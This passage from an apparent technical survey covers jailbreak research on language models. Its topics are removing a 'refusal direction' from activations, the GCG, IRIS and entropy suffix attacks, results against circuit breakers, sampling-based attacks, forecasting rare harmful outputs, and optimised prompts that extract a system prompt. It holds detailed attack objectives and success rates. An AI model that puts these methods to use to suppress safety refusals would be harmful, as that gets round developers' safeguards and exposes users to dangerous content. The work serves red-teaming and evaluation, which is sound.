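The same study gives examples of responses that neither refuse nor answer the request. One repeats the target sentence over and over, and another agrees and then changes the subject. The phrase check counts these as successes, and it rejects some harmful answers because they end with a disclaimer. On 300 responses labelled by hand, the phrase check was right 74% of the time and the HarmBench classifier 80%. An objective built from refusal phrases can also be satisfied by a response that doesn't answer the request, because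 the response only has to avoid those phrases.

### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Andy Arditi and colleagues, locates refusal in the activations. The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

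They did this in every layer, at each token between the request and the response. They then kept the candidate direction that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests while changing other behaviour as little as possible.

Write r̂ for the same direction scaled to length 1. The projection r̂ · h measures how far an activation h extends along it. Removing the direction subtracts that part and leaves the rest:

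h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

In two dimensions, if r̂ is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), the projection of h onto r̂ is 3, and removing that component leaves (0, 4). The researchers removed the direction in every layer and at every token of the prompt and response. An equivalent edit to the weights makes the change permanent. To induce refusal, they added r to the activations of a single layer.

In 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction suppressed refusal and adding it induced refusal. With the direction added, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

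Removing the refusal direction was less effective on some models. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the HarmBench classifier counted 23% of responses as successes when the model had its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and 80% without it. The direction was absent from the activations in both cases, so something else must have blocked most of the harmful answers when the system prompt was present. A Qwen model of the same size scored 79% with its system prompt and 75% without it.

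Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" after what it does, and accept that it might represent a concept such as harm or danger. Comparing harmful with harmless requests cannot separate the subject of a request from the model's decision to refuse it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead compares requests that a model refused with requests it did not refuse. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, at different tokens of the prompt. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal direction while the model still registered the request as harmful.

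### What the projection loss rewards

Some suffixes suppress the refusal direction even though nobody designed them to. Arditi and colleagues took one suffix that worked on a small Qwen model and found that it lowered the projection to about the level of harmless requests. Random suffixes of the same length left it high. This was a single suffix on a single model, but it suggested aiming at the projection directly:

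L(x) = average of (r̂ · h)² over chosen layers and tokens of the prompt

The loss is zero when the activations have no component along the refusal direction. Calculating it only requires running the model on the prompt, without generating a response.

The loss does not depend on any other part of the activation. In the two-dimensional example, moving (3, 4) to (0, 4) brings the loss to zero, and so does moving it to (0, −20). If the second coordinate helped represent the subject of the request, moving to (0, −20) could make the model answer a different question. Removing the direction avoids this problem where the edit is made, because it changes only the first coordinate.

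A suffix could also lower the projection by making the whole prompt resemble a harmless one. In the Qwen experiment, the parts of the model that contributed most to the refusal signal normally drew on the harmful request, but drew mainly on the suffix when it was present. If the rest of the model also used the request less, the response would be off topic.

Finally, the loss covers only the prompt. The refusal signal may return while the model writes its response, whereas direct removal suppresses it at each new token. A lower loss therefore does not necessarily make a harmful answer more likely.

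### IRIS

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, began by making one ordinary GCG suffix for each of fifty requests and trying every suffix on every request. Oddly, the suffixes did better on average across all fifty requests than on the requests they were made for. The researchers suspected that the successful suffixes were disabling refusal in general instead of forcing a particular opening to the response. They also found that repeated searches gave very uneven results, which explains part of the pattern.

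Their objective, IRIS, adds the refusal signal to a target string:

L(x) = −(1 − β) × log P(y | x) + β × Σ (r̂ · h)²

The sum covers the activations at the last prompt token in every layer, and β sets the balance between the terms. The target y is the model's own response to the request after the refusal direction is removed. IRIS therefore also rewards a specific answer to the request, unlike an objective that only suppresses refusal.

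The table compares IRIS with the standard objective, using GCG for both. The researchers optimised every suffix on Llama 3 and then tested it on the other models. Llama Guard 2 classified one greedy response to each of fifty AdvBench requests.

| Model tested | Affirmative prefix | IRIS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2% | 58% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 8% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 12% | 82% |
| Mistral 0.1 | 44% | 90% |
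| Mistral 0.2 | 8% | 90% |

The refusal term probably accounts for most of the gain on Llama 3, since IRIS still reached about 50% with the standard prefix as its target. However, the baseline was weak. Geisler and colleagues obtained 35% on Llama 3 with the standard prefix, although they used different requests and a different judge. Suffixes found with IRIS also transferred to several commercial models of the time.

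Huang and colleagues report that, against a Llama 3 model with a circuit breaker, IRIS succeeded on 25% of HarmBench requests and GCG with the standard prefix succeeded on 2.5%, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. IRIS was at a disadvantage because its search used only the undefended model, while the GCG figure comes from the original circuit-breaker study, where the search had full access to the defended one. But IRIS also had advantages unrelated to its objective, since it used AutoDAN, a genetic search that starts from a hand-written jailbreak, and the researchers selected the best of fifty suffixes.

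A fairer comparison runs AutoDAN with and without the IRIS objective on fifty new AdvBench requests, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge. Adding the objective raised the success rate from 34% to 46% on the Llama 3 circuit-breaker model and lowered it from 70% to 56% on a Mistral one. The differences are six and seven requests, in opposite directions, so they do not show that aiming at the refusal signal helps against circuit breakers.

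IRIS with GCG did better, at 74% and 90%, but the study gives no figures for GCG with the standard prefix on these two models. Llama Guard is also a doubtful judge here, since two versions of it have given high harmfulness scores to gibberish from a circuit-breaker model. Huang and colleagues found the opposite error, with judges missing harmful answers more often under IRIS than under other attacks, for instance when the answers were in a foreign language.

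### No refusal, and almost no harmful content

Cakar and colleagues optimised only the refusal signal, without a target string. They tried several versions of the loss on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, ranging from one that covered a single layer and token to one that covered all layers and all prompt tokens. Each version produced one suffix for use with every request. The table shows success rates on new requests by three measures.

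| Method | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix, affirmative prefix | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix, refusal signal at one layer and token | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Suffix, refusal signal at all layers and tokens | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direction removed from the activations | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The broadest loss almost never worked as measured by the HarmBench classifier, though it appears nearly as effective as direct removal if success means the absence of refusal phrases. Checking for those phrases was a poor measure even without an attack, since 39% of the responses to plain requests passed the check and none were harmful.

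Cakar and colleagues conclude that suppressing refusal everywhere works better than suppressing it in one place, and that refusal is therefore spread across the model. That ranking depends on the phrase check. Under the HarmBench classifier, the narrow loss scores slightly higher, at 4% against 1%, but that difference is too small to rank the two losses.

With the refusal direction removed, the same model gave responses that the classifier judged harmful for 62% of the requests, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the suffixes' failure. The suffixes must have suppressed refusal less completely than the phrase check suggests, or damaged the responses, or both.

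Incoherent text would produce this pattern, because it contains neither refusals nor harmful content. The study did not measure coherence in this experiment. In a separate experiment with a faster search and a target string, the smallest Gemma 3 model scored 100% on the phrase check after it had become incoherent.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, show that a harm score alone can leave out important information about a model's responses. They tested defences against removal of the refusal direction, measuring harm, coherence and directness, meaning whether a response answers the question. One defended Gemma 2 model had a harm score of 0.007, which looks almost perfectly safe, but only 17% of its responses were direct.

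The search by Cakar and colleagues was also short and weak, and its affirmative-prefix suffix scored 0% by the HarmBench classifier. Geisler and colleagues reached 32% on this model with a separate suffix for each request, and Arditi and colleagues list a 20% success rate for a version of GCG that also applies general suffixes to every request. A longer search might raise the 1% considerably. The search also used only one old, small model, and larger or more recent ones could behave differently. But weak optimisation does not explain why the suffixes did so much better on one measure than on the other.

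Akar's thesis helps separate the effects of the objective from those of the search, because it also tests the target activations that the search tries to reproduce. The loss compares the whole activation with its target, so a suffix cannot improve its score by changing everything except the refusal signal. The table gives the results for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 22 requests.

| Method | No refusal phrase | HarmBench classifier |
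|---|---|---|
| Suffix, affirmative prefix | 36% | 14% |
| Suffix, target activations | 91% | 27% |
| Target activations imposed directly | 82% | 50% |

A perfect search for these activations would have succeeded on about half of the requests, according to the HarmBench classifier. The suffixes succeeded on five fewer, or roughly a quarter of all the requests, so both the target and the search limited the result. On a small Qwen 3 model, the affirmative prefix did slightly better than the activation target (50% against 41%), so the activation target's advantage on Gemma may not hold for other models.

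### One direction, several or a cone

The projection loss is a complete measure of refusal only if refusal depends on a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) dispute that it does in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They used gradients, rather than subtracting averages, to train a direction that causes refusal when added and, when removed, stops refusal with little effect on responses to harmless requests.

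They then searched for whole regions of such directions. A cone with basis directions b₁ to b_N contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive

Every model tested had cones of up to five dimensions in which the sampled directions controlled refusal, although some directions in the higher-dimensional cones worked poorly. Larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

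Basis directions at right angles can still affect each other. Removing one in early layers changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, calling two directions representationally independent if removing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged in every layer. They found several directions that approximately met this condition and still controlled refusal. On a small Gemma 2 model, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction.

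Wollschläger and colleagues ran GCG with an affirmative prefix and an extra term that penalised one of the independent directions. The resulting suffixes greatly reduced the signal along that direction and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. Prompt search can therefore reach refusal mechanisms that the original direction misses. However, the prefix may have contributed to the success. The researchers also acknowledge that training all the directions on the same target responses may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

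*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also finds many refusal directions, but steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. This was true even though the directions for its eleven kinds of refusal typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The study attributes this to a core of refusal features that the directions share, with other features shaping the style of the refusal.

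These results conflict less than the titles suggest, because one direction can be enough to switch refusal off without being the only one that can. Whether there are other such directions matters most when a search fails. On the single-direction view, a prompt with a projection of zero should not be refused, so a refusal means that the search or the estimate of the direction was poor. If there are several independent directions, the prompt may have suppressed one and left the others active. A cone causes a similar problem. Suppose b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular and an activation extends 5 units along b₂ and none along b₁. Its projection on b₁ is zero, but its projection on the direction halfway between them is 5/√2, or about 3.5. Under a loss that covers only b₁, this prompt would be a complete success. Penalising several directions would help, but only with directions that researchers have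 already found.

A model can also stop refusing because of a change to something other than its refusal signal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) suppressed refusal with a direction for a compliant persona. The cosine similarity between this direction and the refusal direction was only −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, while exact opposites would have a similarity of −1. The persona direction therefore did not simply cancel the refusal signal. A search that only tries to cancel that signal could miss prompts that stop refusals by changing the persona.

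The geometry may partly be an accident of training. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces it to repetitive refusals in the training data. The argument uses stable rank, a measure of how many directions a set of vectors effectively occupies. For the first tokens of the refusals, it equals

1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal begins with the same token, and 5 if five tokens are equally common. More varied openings can spread the training updates over more directions, and in a model with one billion parameters they made refusal harder to remove with a single direction. The evidence comes from that one small model, but it is a reason to doubt that a loss built for one model's refusals will suit a model trained differently.

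The projection is also only as good as the estimate of the direction. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found that refusal directions still affected refusal when transferred between transformers, the usual design for language models, and models with a quite different design. When they used a direction to induce refusal, the result depended on where in a layer they had estimated it, but not on where they applied it.

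A developer can also make the estimate useless. Brugere and colleagues trained models so that harmful and harmless requests overlapped along the difference in means, but the models still refused harmful requests. With the direction removed, a Qwen 2.5 model's harm score was 0.80 before this training and 0.05 after it. They did not test prompt searches, but the projection loss would give such a search little guidance on these models.

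### Does removing refusal leave capability intact?

A tester could remove the refusal direction to see what a safety-trained model is able to do, provided that the removal disabled refusal and changed nothing else. For this test to work, refusal training must have left the relevant knowledge in place, the removed direction must play no part in producing good answers, and harmless benchmarks must reveal any damage that would affect answers to dangerous questions.

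The benchmark evidence is fairly good. Arditi and colleagues tested models before and after removal on MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The table gives scores for the largest Llama 3 and Qwen models they tested.

| Benchmark | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 79.9 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
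| ARC | 71.8 | 71.5 | 67.6 | 67.2 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 90.8 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 61.8 | 59.5 | 56.4 | 55.0 |

Only TruthfulQA scores fell consistently. The benchmark includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, so changing refusal could plausibly affect the scores. Part of the damage comes from the choice of direction. In seven models tested by Wollschläger and colleagues, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 5.6 points, while removing their trained direction lowered them by 3.1. They also found that, in many models, most candidate directions obtained by subtracting averages had large side effects, so the good benchmark results apply to a carefully selected direction.

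Coherence is harder to assess. Arditi and colleagues saw no loss of coherence in the responses they read, but they consider all their measures flawed. They also ran their benchmarks without the usual chat formatting, and the results are weak evidence about long, open-ended answers. The third requirement has the least support, because school mathematics may survive an edit that damages knowledge closer to the removed direction, as the TruthfulQA results may indicate.

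The results on harmful requests are also inconclusive. When Cakar and colleagues removed the refusal direction, at least 36% of the responses contained no refusal phrase, yet the HarmBench classifier did not label them harmful. The model may have evaded the request, been damaged by the removal or lacked the knowledge to answer, or the classifier may have been wrong. Nobody checked whether the information in the responses labelled harmful was correct.

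A suffix that lowers the same projection may reduce capability even if removal does not. Removal deletes one component of each activation and leaves the request unchanged, whereas a suffix adds unrelated text that can also alter the rest of the activation. Other attacks on prompts can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Developers who have a helpful-only model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, may need neither method.

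## Average, most likely and rare responses

Because chatbots sample their responses, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. "The model's response" can therefore mean its most likely response, its average response, or the worst one it gives in many tries. These correspond to the mode, the mean and the tail of its distribution of responses. A search that changes one of them may have little effect on the others.

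### Mode, mean and tail

Suppose a model gives the same refusal to a prompt 30% of the time and complies the other 70%, with its compliant responses spread evenly over a thousand wordings. Its most likely response is the refusal, since each compliant wording has a probability of only 0.07%. On average, though, the model complies. Greedy decoding builds a response one token at a time, so it only approximates the most likely response and could produce either the refusal or a compliant response here.

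Over many prompts, greedy decoding can still be a fair guide to the average. In experiments by Beyer and colleagues, greedy responses succeeded 16.4% of the time and single random responses 14.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, greedy decoding is a poor guide to rare responses. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response on each try, the greedy response will usually be harmless, but the chance of at least one harmful response is about 39% in 50 tries (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and over 99% in 500.

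A search for the mode should try to make the greedy response harmful. A search for the mean should raise the expected score, and a search for the tail should raise the highest score among K responses. With one request and a yes-or-no judge, the mean and tail objectives rank prompts the same way, because the chance of at least one harmful response in K, 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, rises with p, the chance that a single response is harmful. They can rank prompts differently when the judge scores harm by degree. Suppose prompt A always produces a mildly harmful response that scores 0.5, while prompt B produces responses that score 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. A has the higher average, at 0.5 against 0.1, but 50 tries with B have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one response that scores 1.

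The number of tries can also change which of two models looks safer. In an invented example, the first model always gives harmful answers to a fifth of the requests and never to the others, while the second has a 5% chance of giving a harmful answer to any request on each try.

| | One response per request | Fifty responses per request, any one suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Fails always, on a fifth of requests | 20% | 20% |
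| Fails 5% of the time, on every request | 5% | 92% |

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, calculate how much a set of harmless responses can rule out. If n random responses include no bad one, the probability of a bad response is, with 95% confidence, at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This upper limit is 95% after one response, about 6% after 50, and 1% after 300. A single harmless response therefore provides very little evidence about rare responses. Scholten and colleagues found that models trained to forget certain information could appear to have forgotten it under greedy decoding but still reveal it when sampled repeatedly.

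For everyday development, Scholten and colleagues propose a simpler score, the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation. If 1% of a prompt's responses score 1 and the rest score 0, a multiple of two gives 0.01 + 2 × 0.10, or about 0.21, so the rare responses count for far more than they do in the average.

### Dividing a budget between search and sampling

Beyer and colleagues treat an attack as a computation budget that a tester can use to improve the prompt or to sample more responses. Most attacks like GCG use almost all of it on the prompt. The one response that GCG normally generates at the end takes less than 0.01% of its computation. One GCG step takes about as much computation as sampling 92 responses, and a step of the judge-guided version takes as much as sampling 392.

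The study applied five attacks to 100 HarmBench requests and scored the responses with StrongREJECT. Its four main models were Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, Llama 3 with a circuit breaker, and the Llama 2 model that Qi and colleagues had trained to recover after a harmful opening. With the same total computation, shifting some of it from search to sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. Matching the harm that the original attacks achieved took up to a hundred times less computation, and the most efficient way to do so used 100 to 200 responses. Taking all the samples from the final prompt worked about as well as spreading them over the search.

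The table shows success rates for two of the attacks, with one response and with the best of fifty.

| Model | GCG, one response | GCG, fifty | Judge-guided GCG, one response | Judge-guided GCG, fifty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 25% | 73% | 37% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 32% | 65% | 37% | 68% |
| Llama 3 with circuit breaker | 3% | 12% | 4% | 13% |
| Llama 2 with deeper safety training | 6% | 37% | 12% | 54% |

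Under ordinary GCG, Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when one response is sampled per request, but less safe when fifty are. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's tendency to produce rare but severe responses. The differences of 7 and 8 points on 100 requests could be noise, but a second set of GCG results in the same study shows the same reversal, with 20% for Gemma against 37% for Llama 3.1 on one response and 87% against 79% on fifty. The order also held after correction for the judge's false positives. None of the other four attacks reversed the ranking, and without any attack Gemma remained the safer model even at 1,000 responses per request. The reversal is therefore specific to these two models under GCG, and gives no reason to expect rankings to reverse whenever more responses are sampled.

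The ranking of models can change in a similar way without an attack. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 responses from each of five models to each of the 313 StrongREJECT questions. Llama 3.1 gave a harmful greedy response to 1.6% of the questions, but gave at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples to 74% of them. For Olmo 3, the most resistant model, the figures were 0.3% and 18%. Llama 3.1 at first answered fewer questions harmfully than a Qwen 2.5 model, but after 1,000 samples per question it answered more. Some of the rise in harmful responses may come from false positives, which accumulate as more responses are sampled.

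### An objective without a target or a judge

If a tester plans to sample many responses, a search can aim for variety and leave it to the sampling to find something harmful. The entropy objective of Beyer and colleagues does this for the first token of the response. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ, summed over every permitted first token i

If one token has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. If all four have 25%, it is 1.39. The search uses −H as its loss, so it favours prompts that make many openings about equally likely. It excludes special tokens, such as the one that ends a response, because they would add variety without producing usable text.

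The objective needs no affirmative prefix, and it needs a judge only after the search. It probably works because many models refuse with a few stock openings. A prompt that makes other openings more likely makes these less likely, and the model may then continue into an answer. But the loss doesn't measure harm. A prompt that led to a wide variety of harmless openings would score very well, so the objective is not consistent.

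The table compares it with the affirmative prefix after a full-length GCG search.

| Model | Prefix, one response | Entropy, one response | Prefix, fifty | Entropy, fifty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 20% | 6% | 87% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 | 37% | 29% | 79% | 84% |
| Llama 3 with circuit breaker | 2% | 1% | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 2 with deeper safety training | 4% | 1% | 52% | 55% |

The entropy objective did worse than the affirmative prefix on all four models when the test allowed one response. With fifty responses, it did better on two models and worse on two, but with only 100 requests, the margins were too small to rank the objectives. Its clearest advantage was speed. After a very short search, it reached 64% on Llama 3.1 with fifty responses, compared with 46% for the prefix, and 56% against 44% on Gemma. Beyer and colleagues suggest starting a search with entropy and then switching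 to the prefix.

Raising the sampling temperature did not have the same effect. At high temperatures the whole text becomes incoherent, whereas the entropy objective disturbs only the first token. On Llama 3.1, sampling fifty responses to plain requests succeeded 46% of the time and sampling 1,000 succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 84% for fifty responses under the entropy attack. Extending the objective to later tokens did no better and sometimes produced incoherent text.

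The harmful responses found with the entropy objective also began more like the model's ordinary answers than those obtained with a fixed prefix. This may explain the result on the Llama 2 model, whose extra training had taught it to recover from one kind of harmful opening. The entropy objective could find others. Beyer and colleagues offer this explanation only as a conjecture, and the affirmative prefix did nearly as well on that model.

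### Fewer refusals, similar answers

When Beyer and colleagues plotted StrongREJECT scores during the attacks, the responses fell roughly into three groups. Refusals scored below 0.1. Responses that complied but were incomplete or irrelevant mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers scored higher. These groups remained recognisable throughout a GCG search. The search reduced refusals, but the proportion of harmful answers among the other responses hardly changed.

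The probability of harm is the product of two factors:

P(harm) = P(no refusal) × P(harm | no refusal)

Suppose a model complies with 10% of requests and 40% of its compliant responses are harmful. The success rate, meaning the share of all responses that are harmful, is then 4%. If a search raises compliance to 50% while 40% of compliant responses are still harmful, the success rate rises fivefold to 20%.

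GCG behaved this way on three of the four models in the experiments. On the Llama 2 model with deeper safety training, the share of compliant responses that were harmful changed as well, perhaps because there was more to gain after the first few tokens.

Most of the other attacks did not even reduce refusals much. Beyer and colleagues took fifty responses from the prompt at each stage of a search and compared them with fifty from the first prompt. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved their prompts. AutoDAN starts from hand-written jailbreaks, which were already very effective on the two undefended models. Such attacks may therefore succeed partly by making many attempts rather than by finding better prompts.

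The judge-guided version of GCG showed nearly the same pattern as GCG itself, although its objective directly rewards harm. This counts against the obvious explanation for GCG's pattern, which is that the affirmative prefix rewards only agreement. The researchers first suspected a mismatch between judges, because the HarmBench classifier had guided the search while StrongREJECT scored the results. They repeated the attack with StrongREJECT in both roles and got similar results, and they do not know why.

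The flat human ratings in *A Coin Flip for Safety* point the same way, but only for responses that a judge had accepted.

### Reconciling this with the judge-guided attack's success

The finding can be true even though the judged-harm objective of Geisler and colleagues raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 35% to 73%. That objective may have done so just by suppressing more refusals. By the product above, if 73% of compliant responses were harmful under either objective, an increase in compliance from 48% to 100% would account for the whole gain.

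The way the objective works makes this plausible. Early in a search, most of the sampled responses are refusals, so their scores mainly steer the search away from refusing. The HarmBench classifier's nearly all-or-nothing scores also provide little guidance, as Geisler and colleagues acknowledge. Making a vague answer slightly more useful may not raise its score until it crosses the judge's threshold.

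Suppression may be only part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues got gains from better opening sentences, which suggests that an objective can also affect what a model writes after it begins to comply.

Differences in measurement could also contribute. Geisler and colleagues tested the same greedy response that their search had targeted, and a search can push that response over the threshold while random responses stay as mixed as before. Their judge, the HarmBench classifier, also accepts some incomplete answers that StrongREJECT would put in the middle group, so it can count a move from refusal to empty compliance as a success. Beyer and colleagues used a shorter search and StrongREJECT, and in their tests the judge-guided attack gained much less on Llama models without deeper safety training: 5 points on Llama 3.1 with one response, and 1 point on the model with a circuit breaker.

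Combining results across requests might also hide improvement. Suppose that at first only an easy request gets compliant responses, and 40% of them are harmful. The search then raises that share to 60%, but it also gets an equal number of compliant responses to a hard request, and only 20% of those are harmful. The combined share is still 40%, even though compliant responses to the easy request are now harmful more often.

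A direct test would use the same amount of compute for both objectives, sample many random responses to each request, and have people sort them into refusals, empty compliance and harmful answers. If the judged-harm objective raised only the compliance rate on each request, refusal suppression would explain its advantage. If it also raised the share of harmful answers among compliant ones, the flat curves would have failed to show part of the search's effect.

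### Forecasting rare behaviour

A successful search shows that a bad response is possible, but not how often it will occur in use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about automated attacks in general, which steer towards failures and so do not show how probable those failures are. A response can be rare because few prompts lead to it, or because a given prompt leads to it only occasionally, and a forecast has to allow for both.

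Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour. They estimate how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases. If Q(n) is the level that one query in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in a small test. With c = 32 and k = 0.30, the formula gives these values:

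| Number of queries | −log Q(n) | Elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A tester who has run 1,000 queries can observe the first two rows and forecast the others. The tester can do this even if no query produced the behaviour, as long as they can measure each query's small probability of producing it. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, but a particular set of queries may not follow it.

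In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write many queries seeking dangerous chemical and biological information. They used up to 1,000 of these to forecast results for much larger sets. They compared their method with a baseline that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast that is off by a factor of ten.

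| Forecast quantity | Extrapolation from the highest values | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The method clearly beat the baseline, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. With 900 queries and a target of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

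These figures mostly concern the probability of one fixed sentence for each topic, because a program can calculate that without sampling responses. This applies the target-string idea to measuring risk, so it misses responses that give the same information in other words. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole responses and checked them for an important term. Its forecasts of the highest probability were off by only about a factor of 1.5 on average, but they extended to at most 10,000 queries. Even this test did not measure capability, because a response can contain the right term and still give wrong instructions.

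The approach also worked on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, where the researchers varied the system prompt. But they never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and they always assumed that future queries would resemble those in the test. Users who adapt their prompts to the model would break that assumption. Jones and colleagues note that optimisation, by contrast, may find failures too rare to matter in practice, or miss common ones if it searches in the wrong place.

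Angell and colleagues use a judge to assess complete responses instead of looking for a fixed sentence, and they use importance sampling to reduce the number of responses needed. They steer the model's activations to create an unsafe version, sample from it, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose the unsafe version gives one harmful response half the time, and the original gives it once in 10,000 tries. The weight is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, and since half the samples count, the estimate averages 0.0001, which is the original model's rate. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It needs access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only fairly small models that do not reason before answering.

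Rewording a question without adversarial intent could change the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Llama 3.1, the estimate rose from about one in eight million to 28% under the worst of 25 rewordings. An estimate for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to risk in deployment. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded questions to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but both sets came from the same source.

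Developers can use real queries instead of inventing them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the beginnings of past ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next response. Across three releases in the GPT-5 series, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates measured later. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses instead of 35.2, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real environment closely enough. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's, though they did better where rates had changed substantially.

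Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of responses. A behaviour at that rate would occur 30,000 times in a billion responses, so they still recommend stress tests for rarer risks.

Eshra and colleagues' method can estimate rarer events by writing a small probability as a product of larger ones. If a tenth of prompts reach a first level of severity, a tenth of those reach a second, and so on, the chance of reaching the fourth level is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. The search concentrates on severe cases while keeping track of how rare they are. Eshra and colleagues have tested it only on overlong and repetitive responses, using prompts that a program generates from random numbers. The estimates varied greatly with how the program generated the prompts, so they can be used to compare models but not to predict how often real users will encounter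 the behaviour.

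## Exact strings and described behaviours beyond harmful requests

Much unwanted behaviour occurs in response to requests that the model doesn't refuse. For example, it may invent a fact when discussing history, or flatter a user when discussing their business plan. An affirmative prefix is useless as a target in these cases because the model already answers. The tester has to specify the unwanted behaviour itself, either as an exact string or as a written description.

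### When the exact string is the harm

Sometimes the harm consists of producing one particular text. A chatbot with a password in its system prompt does harm by printing the password, and a model trained on private emails does harm by reproducing one. A software agent can do harm by issuing a command that deletes files. If y* is that text, then

P(harm | x) = P(y* | x)

and lowering the loss, −log P(y* | x), always makes the harm more likely. The target-string objective is consistent here, and it needs no judge.

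Geiping, Shu and colleagues gave early examples in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024). They used GCG to find prompts for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. One prompt made the model return a particular web address, and another made it reveal its system prompt against its instructions. Both were gibberish. The second worked on arbitrary system prompts, so an attacker would not need to know the system prompt in advance.

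The equation fails if other texts would do the same harm. A password written with spaces between its letters is still leaked, but the loss does not count it, so the probability of the exact string is only a lower bound on the probability of a leak.

The source of the string can also matter. A test for memorisation has to keep the target text out of the prompt, because repeating a private email that is already there does not show that the model memorised it. A test for a destructive command can include the command in the prompt, because the command deletes the files whether the model composed it or copied it.

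### Training a model to find prompts

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) applied one training method to both exact strings and described behaviours in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. They trained an investigator, a language model that reads a target and writes a prompt to elicit it. Most of the computation happens once, during training, whereas GCG starts a new search for every target.

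For strings, the investigator's objective is the average of

log P(y | x) + β₁ × H + β₂ × log P(x)

Here y is the target string and x is the investigator's prompt. The entropy term H rewards variety in the investigator's prompts, and log P(x) rewards prompts that are likely under the target model.

Training has three stages:

1. The researchers collect ordinary prompts and the target model's responses, then train the investigator to predict the prompt from the response.
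2. The investigator writes several prompts for each target string. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour those that make the string more likely.
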